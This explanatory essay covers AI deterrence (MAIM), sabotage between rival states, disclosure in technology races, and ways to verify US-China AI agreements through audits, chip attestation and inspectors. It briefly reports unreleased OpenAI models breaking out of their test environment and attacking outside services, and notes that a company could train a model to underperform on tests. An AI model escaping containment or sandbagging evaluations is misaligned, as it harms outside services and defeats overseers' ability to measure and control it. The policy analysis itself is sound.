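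In all these examples, the uncertainty is mainly about the response. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down a power grid, and air defences can track an aircraft that crosses a border. With AI research, it is also uncertain whether the red line has been crossed. A law against unreasonable speed can work because drivers have speedometers and police have radar. Under MAIM, rival states have no comparable way to measure how fast a laboratory's research is advancing, and even the laboratory's own measurements are unreliable.

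Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, the first acts of sabotage can show a rival what the saboteur will not tolerate. This works only if the rival recognises them as sabotage. A laboratory that discovered damage like that done by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 might blame its models when a foreign government was responsible, and so miss the warning. It might also blame a foreign government for damage its models had done, and its own government might retaliate.

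Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government could see these far more easily than a change in how a laboratory does research. But such a line would require the United States and China to give up data centres they already have, along with some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines and think better transparency would help governments enforce them.

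### Would sabotage stop a project?

Even a rival that found a project in time might not be able to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere, and that future research may depend less on any single site. Abecassis expects most sabotage to cause only delays, because a developer that noticed the damage could return to an earlier version of its model. He reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both but stopped neither. He had not seen even physical strikes end AI development in any exercise, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

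A delay could still preserve the balance of power. In the earlier example, a state that started three months ahead and worked at 1.9 times the old pace was 13.8 months ahead after a year. If sabotage cost it six months of work during that year, it would be only 2.4 months ahead. But if both states lost six months to sabotage, the lead would still grow to 8.4 months. Mutual sabotage gives everyone more time, but to preserve the balance, the state that is behind needs to lose less time than its rival.

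Preventing a project from starting is harder than delaying it. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would not be worth the consequences. Suppose a project costs a state 10 and success is worth 40. If sabotage only stops the project, the state will be deterred only if it expects sabotage to have more than a 75% chance of working. If success is worth 1,000, that figure rises to 99%.

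Secrecy makes such figures very hard to reach, because a rival has to find the project as well as stop it. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding the project and an 80% chance of stopping a project it has found, its overall chance of stopping the project is 40%. To deter a sprint for a prize of 40, the rival would have to add a punishment worth more than 28 whenever it found a project. For a prize of 1,000, the punishment would have to exceed 1,180, which is more than the 1,000 used for nuclear war in an earlier example. This supports Abecassis's view that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, and that punishment is the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

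Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state loses its project whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged. If the loss is about the same either way, the state might as well pursue the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. It might also choose a slower method that frightened its rivals less if they reserved their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research. This is a sensible defence of sabotage as a way to influence a race, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from starting one.

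### Who would carry out the threat?

A target with nuclear weapons can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war over sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy as evidence that vague threats can deter. If they are right, the policy should help deter China from carrying out MAIM's threats against American data centres.

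The RAND researchers also doubt that either country could carry out a large attack. Mazarr, who restated their objections in 2026, says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state might also be able to block an attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, which would give it a reason to hurry. Because nobody would know when the moment of danger had come, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

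Critics also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Other governments might well accept this if a state openly announced such a bid. But a state may sincerely see its own project as defensive, the way many Americans see a lead over China. It would then see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack and choose its response on that basis.

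Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three premises and estimates how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones hold. He assumes the United States is the leader, though he notes the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
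| China then sabotages American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will accurately describe events. Any such figure is a guess, but the breakdown shows where people disagree. Fearon, for example, would presumably put the first estimate lower, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive. One of Delaney's own doubts about that estimate is that Chinese officials may find talk of decisive advantages too speculative. He also thinks that influential people who doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence are more common in China than in the United States.

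The first premise also depends on how much China can see of American research. Delaney expects China to follow it closely, partly because he thinks American companies will fail to keep their secrets. If better security halved his first estimate, the overall chance would fall to about 13%.

He acknowledges that his premises are not fully independent. If China expected the United States to retaliate fiercely, it would be less likely to attack. And if Washington expected China to attack and expected to have to back down afterwards, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race "visibly".

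### Would the standoff last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who later wrote with Rendall, are more sympathetic to deterrence. In *Against racing to AGI*, they think it could slow the most advanced work on both sides, whereas a race speeds it up. This would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to prepare for it. But they doubt that deterrence could stop progress for good, because algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually a state might not need large data centres to go beyond the point where deterrence had held it.

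Cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the milder options, might also stop working if a laboratory used thousands of AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. Its rivals could then threaten only missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes a particular data centre is training the most advanced AI yet, perhaps because its rival has started to hide its work. In their scenario, the government fires missiles at the building to keep its threat credible.

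They add that MAIM works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. An American president who thinks of AI as an ordinary industry will not expect China to attack a data centre, and so will not hold back. They are unsure whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

By 2026 some of the debate had moved from whether MAIM's threats would work to whether they addressed the right danger. Mazarr argued that superintelligence would emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so no state would have a single moment in which to seize a monopoly. He also reported that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American leaders assumed that they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts saw a gradual competition. This is evidence against the claim that MAIM already describes the world, though a sudden acceleration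 in AI progress could change views in both countries.

At RAND, Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI industry, and Frelinger and Mueller also want to make it more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja share the fear of attack but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI projects should stay vulnerable. If a state hardened its projects while refusing talks and transparency, they would take this as confirming its "belligerent intentions". If Washington followed the RAND researchers' advice and Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, American precautions against an attack could give China a reason to launch one.

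### Does MAIM reward hiding?

Hiding a sprint takes effort, so a state would usually have little reason to do it unless it feared sabotage. MAIM creates that reason by threatening sabotage. Suppose success is worth 40, an open sprint costs 10 and a hidden one costs 15. Rivals have a 90% chance of discovering an open sprint and a 30% chance of discovering a hidden one, and they can stop any sprint they discover. The table shows the state's average result.

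| | Rivals never use sabotage | Rivals stop any sprint they discover |
|---|---|---|
| No sprint | 0 | 0 |
| Open sprint | 30 | −6 |
| Hidden sprint | 25 | 13 |

The state would sprint openly if it faced no threat of sabotage. The threat makes an open sprint a losing choice and a hidden one the best available, so it deters the kind of project that rivals could see but moves the work to where they probably can't see it. Debs and Monteiro found a similar problem with hidden weapons programmes, but here the threat itself encourages the hiding.

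MAIM's critics expect states to respond in this way. Arnold thinks a state has good reason to understate its progress, for example by releasing false information, even though this would undermine the whole system. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of threatening massive retaliation, hardening data centres and making it hard for rivals to judge American progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination.

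Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that widespread hiding would be worse for everyone. They write that an opaque, heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation", whereas under MAIM each side could see the other's projects and would know it could stop them. They also argue that wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and punish cheating, so deterrence could lead to agreements that trust alone could not. Both points give the two governments a reason to want mutual openness, but each would still have a reason to hide its own project while the other stays open.

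Whether a state gains by hiding a project depends on how likely rivals are to find it and how much secrecy costs. In the example, a state would give up a hidden sprint if rivals had more than a 62.5% chance of finding it, or, with their chance still at 30%, if hiding it raised the cost from 15 to more than 28. A secret programme that needed new chips, buildings and power stations might well meet one of those conditions, so MAIM could deter it. MAIM is weakest against the quickest route to a secret lead, which is for a laboratory to speed up its research with better software in a data centre that everyone already knows about, because secrecy then adds almost no cost.

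The same incentive applies to information that companies now publish, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on how much of their research is done by AI. If the US government believed that a high enough figure could provoke sabotage, it would have a good reason to ask the companies to stop publishing these figures.

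## When does more information make a standoff safer?

Openness can steady relations between states, as governments often assume, but it can also make an attack more likely. In the earlier example of a state watching for a rival's AI sprint, there was no sprint and no attack when the watcher could always tell whether its rival was sprinting. Real disclosures reveal more than that. They also show who is ahead, who is vulnerable and where the important buildings are, which can help an attacker choose targets. They can correct an exaggerated fear or confirm a justified one.

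### The same facts can calm or provoke

In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 Washington had learned that the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only four, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). This corrected an exaggerated American fear. But that October an American official publicly described the true balance, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for the Soviet shortfall.

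The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed that American fear of the Soviet programme was justified. American officials had known about the programme but underestimated it. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, hurried the American programme, which put a satellite in orbit less than four months later. Sputnik also set a precedent for flying over other countries in space. American spy satellites soon did the same, and their photographs helped to show that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist.

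In the early 1930s Britain resisted arms inspections because they would have revealed its weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections would have shown Germany that Britain was in no condition to attack anyone, and France that Britain could not defend it as promised.

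After the 1991 Gulf War, weapons inspections in Iraq risked giving the United States a target list. To prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the old programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him and had placed spies in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, and they reject the common explanation that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. If they are right, inspections that could reassure Washington would also have helped it remove him.

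### When rivals learn who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

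The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. A higher μ makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less.

| Enmity | Maximum skill | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's skill | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
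|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If each team already knows its own skill, learning the other's makes the race safer in the first row, makes no difference in the third, and makes it more dangerous in the other two. A team that knows only its own skill cuts corners if it is weak, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. Teams that know each other's skill cut corners whenever they are close in skill, even if both are strong. As the range of skill widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

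In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a number *m* for how decisive the race is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum skill of 1.44, letting both sides see each other's skill makes a disaster less likely if *m* is below about 6 and more likely if it is above. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal, so even close rivals gain little by reducing safety, and a team that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. When *m* is high, close rivals know that slightly less safety could win them the race.

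A small lead can become more decisive as a race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long building a bomb would take. Something similar may be happening with AI. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away, which would suggest a race in which openness helps. The faster research that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 makes that less certain, although it does not show that a small lead would decide the outcome.

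The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa to show how secrecy can prevent a race between close rivals. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons from 1979 onwards, and no rival rushed to match it. But none of its neighbours was close to having a bomb, so the case provides little evidence about near equals such as the United States and China.

For a standoff between states, the more serious limitation is that neither model allows an attack. In both, learning that one side is far ahead usually makes the race safer, because the laggard stops cutting corners to try to win. In a real standoff, this could be the most dangerous thing for the laggard to learn, since it might conclude that only an attack could stop the leader. Evidence that its nuclear deterrent would survive might reassure the laggard more than an accurate measurement of the gap.

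### Why proof can expose a state to attack

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring under an arms control deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the state doing the monitoring would gain by attacking or by building up its own forces.

In the earlier example, a state loses 10 units by starting a secret AI sprint, gains 40 if it succeeds, and loses a further 30 if it is caught and attacked. It has no reason to sprint if inspectors would catch it at least 43% of the time. If the inspecting state would gain 30 by destroying the other's laboratories but lose 20 by attacking, whether or not the attack worked, it would be tempted to attack when its chance of success was above 67%. The deal could hold if inspections good enough to catch 43% of sprints gave the inspecting state only a 50% chance of success. But if they revealed enough to raise that chance to 80%, no level of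 inspection would deter a sprint without also tempting it to attack.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. This adds a condition to Debs and Monteiro's account of hidden weapons programmes. A state can usually prove it is not arming by letting inspectors in, so secrecy leads to war only if letting them in is also dangerous.

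The historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because verifying those limits would have required inspections inside factories. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed missile inspections at any place and any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987, after finding a narrower form of inspection that protected their other secrets.

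These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but there are only a few of them, and most involve the same great powers. The model also assumes that inspectors with enough access would certainly catch a cheat. That is plausible for missiles but not for better algorithms, which leave few traces.

### Why AI resists arms control

In Perry World House's collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and both armies and businesses use it widely. Inspectors would have to look closely to distinguish the uses, but because the technology is so widely used, a close look would also reveal many unrelated secrets.

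States accept inspectors in nuclear power plants partly because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. An AI model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also help plan supplies for an army, and inspectors might need access to its code, training data and users to tell which it was doing. That access would also reveal commercial secrets and perhaps military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI itself will fail. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree to keep AI weapons visibly different from civilian products.

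*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing power behind frontier AI somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. Large training runs are conspicuous enough that two governments might be able to warn each other about them without disclosing everything else. But even these warnings would reveal how quickly a state could bring its chips together, where its bottlenecks were, and which sites did national security work.

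*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information that helps a state monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage, so better technology does not necessarily solve the problem. Daley describes how AI could make this worse. A rival's AI could use a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. The laboratory's government would fear this and report less. The rival would then grow more suspicious and ask for more access, which would make the laboratory's government even more afraid of spying.

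Daley's proposal also depends on what each side expects from a lead. Warning each other makes sense for both sides if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a monopoly would have little reason to warn anyone, even though its rival would want a warning even more.

### What states choose to show

In the film *Dr Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an attack, but is attacked before announcing the machine. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a problem with secret weapons: they can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them, but a rival that learns about them may find a defence.

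Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that during long peacetime competitions, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival might be unable to counter it. Their main case is American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does but hide how it works. Anthropic did something similar when it announced Mythos Preview's discoveries but withheld most of the details.

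By these standards, states would hide many of the advantages that AI could give them, because a rival that learned about a software flaw or a training method could repair the flaw or copy the method. Governments would therefore see mainly the strengths that the other side could reveal without undermining them.

Governments could also misread what they see. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the better American ships looked weaker because they kept their missiles inside the hull. A government that judged a rival's AI by its product launches could make the same mistake.

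Green and Long write about competition that lasts years rather than a crisis that lasts days. According to a study on the website of The Republic of Agora (2024), it is still unclear whether revealing a new weapon during a crisis helps. In the earlier example of an intercepted message about a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might reveal a powerful cyberweapon to discourage an American attack, but officials in Washington might take the weapon as confirmation that the breakthrough was real.

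### Would faster progress bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could later make crises safer by helping leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up military contacts, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fierce competition also encourages companies to take less care. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes waited many months before releasing a model, but by 2025 they typically allowed only days or weeks for outside testing.

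Suppose the ambiguous period would last twenty years, with a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk would be about 33%. Shortening the period to five years would cut it to about 10%, as Kreps hopes. But if racing to shorten it raised the yearly risk to 8%, the total would be about 34%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the disagreement is largely about whether racing raises the yearly risk enough to cancel out the benefit of a shorter period.

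Kreps also assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published tests and the scale of training. She acknowledges that a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make such openness less likely, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that it might.

In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be as short as Kreps would like, but states may go through it unable to see what their rivals are doing.

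## What could states show each other, and how could it be checked?

The United States and China could tell each other much more about their AI research without agreeing to slow it down. The measures range from a phone call about an accident, which the other government would have to take on trust, to stationing foreign inspectors next to the chips. More intrusive measures make lying harder but reveal more that a rival could copy or attack. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in earlier arms control.

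Some of the demand for such checks comes from inside AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers of a July statement, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

### Incident notices and hotlines

A rival would learn about AI research through a hotline, or an agreement to report accidents, only when something went wrong. A laboratory that tripled its pace of research without an accident would have nothing to report. In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to IFP, an American policy institute. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If the targets had been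 Chinese, a prompt notice from Washington might have kept Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. It would also have revealed that OpenAI had unreleased models that could do this.

A government could cheat on an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies by staying silent about one, or by calling a deliberate attack an accident. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until two days later, after fallout had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear power station. An AI accident that stayed inside a laboratory would not set off alarms abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify this kind of agreement, but might be able to after five years of serious effort.

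### Published figures

Companies could regularly publish how much of their research is done by AI, how much computing power they use for it, and how far their private models are ahead of their public ones. Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests tracking the share of code changes and experiments that AI agents complete. A company can substantially raise or lower this share by redefining what counts as a task. If agents do nine ten-minute jobs while a researcher spends eight hours on one problem, the agents have completed 90% of the tasks but account for only 16% of the working time.

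*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics, two of which directly concern computing power. The first is how a company divides its chips between activities, since automation could shift chips towards agents working inside the company. A company could hide this shift by recording the agents' work as service to customers. The second is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If the computing power needed normally halves every year and then starts halving every six months, software is improving twice as fast, even if the company has bought no new chips. The second metric comes closest to measuring a software speed-up, but an outsider would need the company's training records to check it.

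The same paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could also hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If five companies were working at the same pace and one tripled its pace, the total would rise by only 40%.

None of the fourteen metrics covers the gap between private and public models. A company could provide this information by reporting when it began using each model internally and how the model scored at the time. Analysts could then avoid the error in the earlier example, where different release delays made an eight-month American lead look like a two-month Chinese one. Tests of public models are a poor substitute for these reports. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's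 independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. A company that wanted to understate the gap could avoid declaring its best model finished, or train it to do badly on the tests.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

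Assessors with inside access can detect a software speed-up, as METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic showed. But they could miss work that a company gave to a separate team or kept outside the agreed scope, and they would learn nothing about a secret government project elsewhere.

Chinese officials would have further reasons for doubt. METR is an American organisation, and Anthropic decides whom to let in. They can read the verdict of the earlier assessment but can't check it, because Anthropic redacted parts of the text. They also couldn't tell whether a future redaction protected a trade secret or something the US government wanted to hide. Using Chinese assessors would solve this problem, but Anthropic would then have to show its research to people who might be spies.

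Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes full-time auditors appointed by an international body. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent because it has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies can thus operate with inspectors permanently on site, but these inspectors report to their own government, not to a rival state. Both sides might accept a mixed team if it were allowed to report only the answers to a few agreed questions, such as whether the pace of research had doubled since the last visit.

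### Declared data centres

Each government could list its large AI data centres, with their owners and the number of chips in each. A rival could check the list against satellite images and sales records, but it would learn little about the pace of research from any of these.

The most obvious way for a state to cheat is to leave a site off its list of declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into policing declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as better software reduces the number of chips needed to violate the agreement. Yet the eight proposals they compare focus more on policing declared sites.

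A state could also cheat by moving chips out of a declared site, and distant servers could help detect this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart warn that if the owner extracted the key, another device could respond in the chip's place.

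### Checking what the chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), breaks the problem into four checks. A verifier must confirm that declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs obeyed the agreed rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration. A sensible cheat would target the weakest check, so if three checks would each catch 90% of violations and the fourth only 20%, the whole system catches about 20%. That is too low for the earlier example, where inspections had to catch at least 43% of sprints to deter one.

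Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator logs every job, including its code and data, and saves snapshots of any model in training. If the logged jobs add up to 7 million chip-hours, the other 200,000, the equivalent of 278 chips running all month, need an explanation. Power meters can help show whether that capacity was idle.

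The log might be false, so the verifier picks parts of it at random and reruns them. Each rerun starts from one snapshot, uses the declared code and data, and should produce the next snapshot. If 1% of the parts are false, rerunning 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false part. Even when the log is accurate, a rerun can differ slightly from the original because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the verifier has to allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit.

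The verifier's equipment needs the real model to rerun a job, but the operator will not hand over its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The two sides could therefore build a small computing centre that both inspect and guard. The operator would send in the encrypted model and log, an agreed program would check one against the other, and only a "pass" or "fail" would come out. That result releases one bit of information, compared with the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte model.

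Some AI chips already offer a version of this called Confidential Computing. The chip lets only an approved program read the encrypted data, then signs the result to show which program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break existing versions, and in a dispute between great powers the attackers would be governments.

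Sometimes a verifier needs to know only what kind of job the chips are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical limit instead, in which inspectors connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that can carry text but are too slow for a large training run. This could stop a data centre from secretly training a large model, but it would do little to stop AI agents from doing research, because agents reading and writing code exchange mostly text.

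Engineers have begun to build verification tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which will rerun work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures.

### Guarantees built into hardware

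A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would use a device attached to each AI chip to do part of an inspector's work. A small "guarantee processor" would handle everything that goes in or out of the chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count the chip's calculations, sign a record of them, or block a job that breaks an agreed rule.

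Both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each make a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand to catch sabotage at the factory. If a state slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, these tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls below 10%. The tests would therefore be more likely to catch preparations for a secret training run, which would need many compromised devices, than for the theft of a protected model, which might take only one.

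Aarne and Petrie also claim that these guarantees could preserve a balance of power. For example, the United States and China might agree that neither would use more than a certain number of chips for AI research, and the devices would enforce the limit. Both governments would have to approve any change. This could prevent violations, which most of the other measures can only reveal. It would also ease the commitment problem, because a later president could not simply order American laboratories to exceed the limit.

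Equal numbers of chips would not guarantee equal power, however. If each side had 100,000 chips and one found methods three times as efficient, it could do as much research as if it had 300,000. To keep the balance, the rules would have to cover which programs the chips ran, but each side would treat its best programs as secrets. A government could also leave the agreement and make chips without the device, though this would take time and give its rival some warning. Finally, generals would worry that the other side might find a way to switch off their chips in a crisis.

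### Inspectors on site

Human inspectors need no new technology, so they could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them in. If they still had doubts about a site, they could ask for its power to be cut, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort.

Inspectors would also need to interview researchers and examine their records to judge how fast research was going. Scher suggests having an AI system read a laboratory's code and report only what bears on the agreement. Inspectors would have to make sure the system saw all the code and nobody had tricked it. A state could cheat by coaching its staff or moving the work before a visit.

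Visits at short notice would make this harder. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a prompt inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever made such a demand, so even a strong legal right may be difficult to use.

### How soon could this work?

The main studies agree that checks that rely on people and paperwork could begin long before those that rely on secure hardware. The estimated dates depend on when each study was published and how much effort it assumes.

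| Measure | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |
| Counting chips on site | Immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Now | Ansari |
| One FlexHEG design for existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Counting calculations on the chip itself | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | Ansari |
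| Rules on what data centres compute | Not in 2025, but within five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The last two estimates are compatible because Harack and colleagues also consider adding separate checking devices to data centres, so states would not have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. They assume a difficult case in which algorithms improve quickly and many small data centres can train one model together. Even so, a government would have to start the five years of serious effort. In August 2026 IFP proposed that the US government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, and that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare for verification.

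A pause in AI development could become harder to monitor the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading state and a follower that have agreed to such a pause. Both keep acquiring chips, so a state that secretly resumed work late in the pause would advance faster than one that cheated at the start. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The agreement can last until month 19, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, deterring a secret sprint would take more monitoring than the agreement was worth.

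The agreement could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but no agreement would be workable if it cost twice as much. These figures depend on invented payoffs, and Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it exposes. A five-year pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would outlast even the agreement with cheaper monitoring.

### Can AI be counted and capped?

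Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that states compete over chip time, models, talent and electricity, none of which inspectors can limit. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it.

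Inspectors can't count what a model can do. Under the 1987 missile treaty, equipment that measured neutrons could tell one type of missile from another (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026), but nothing comparable can measure how dangerous a model is.

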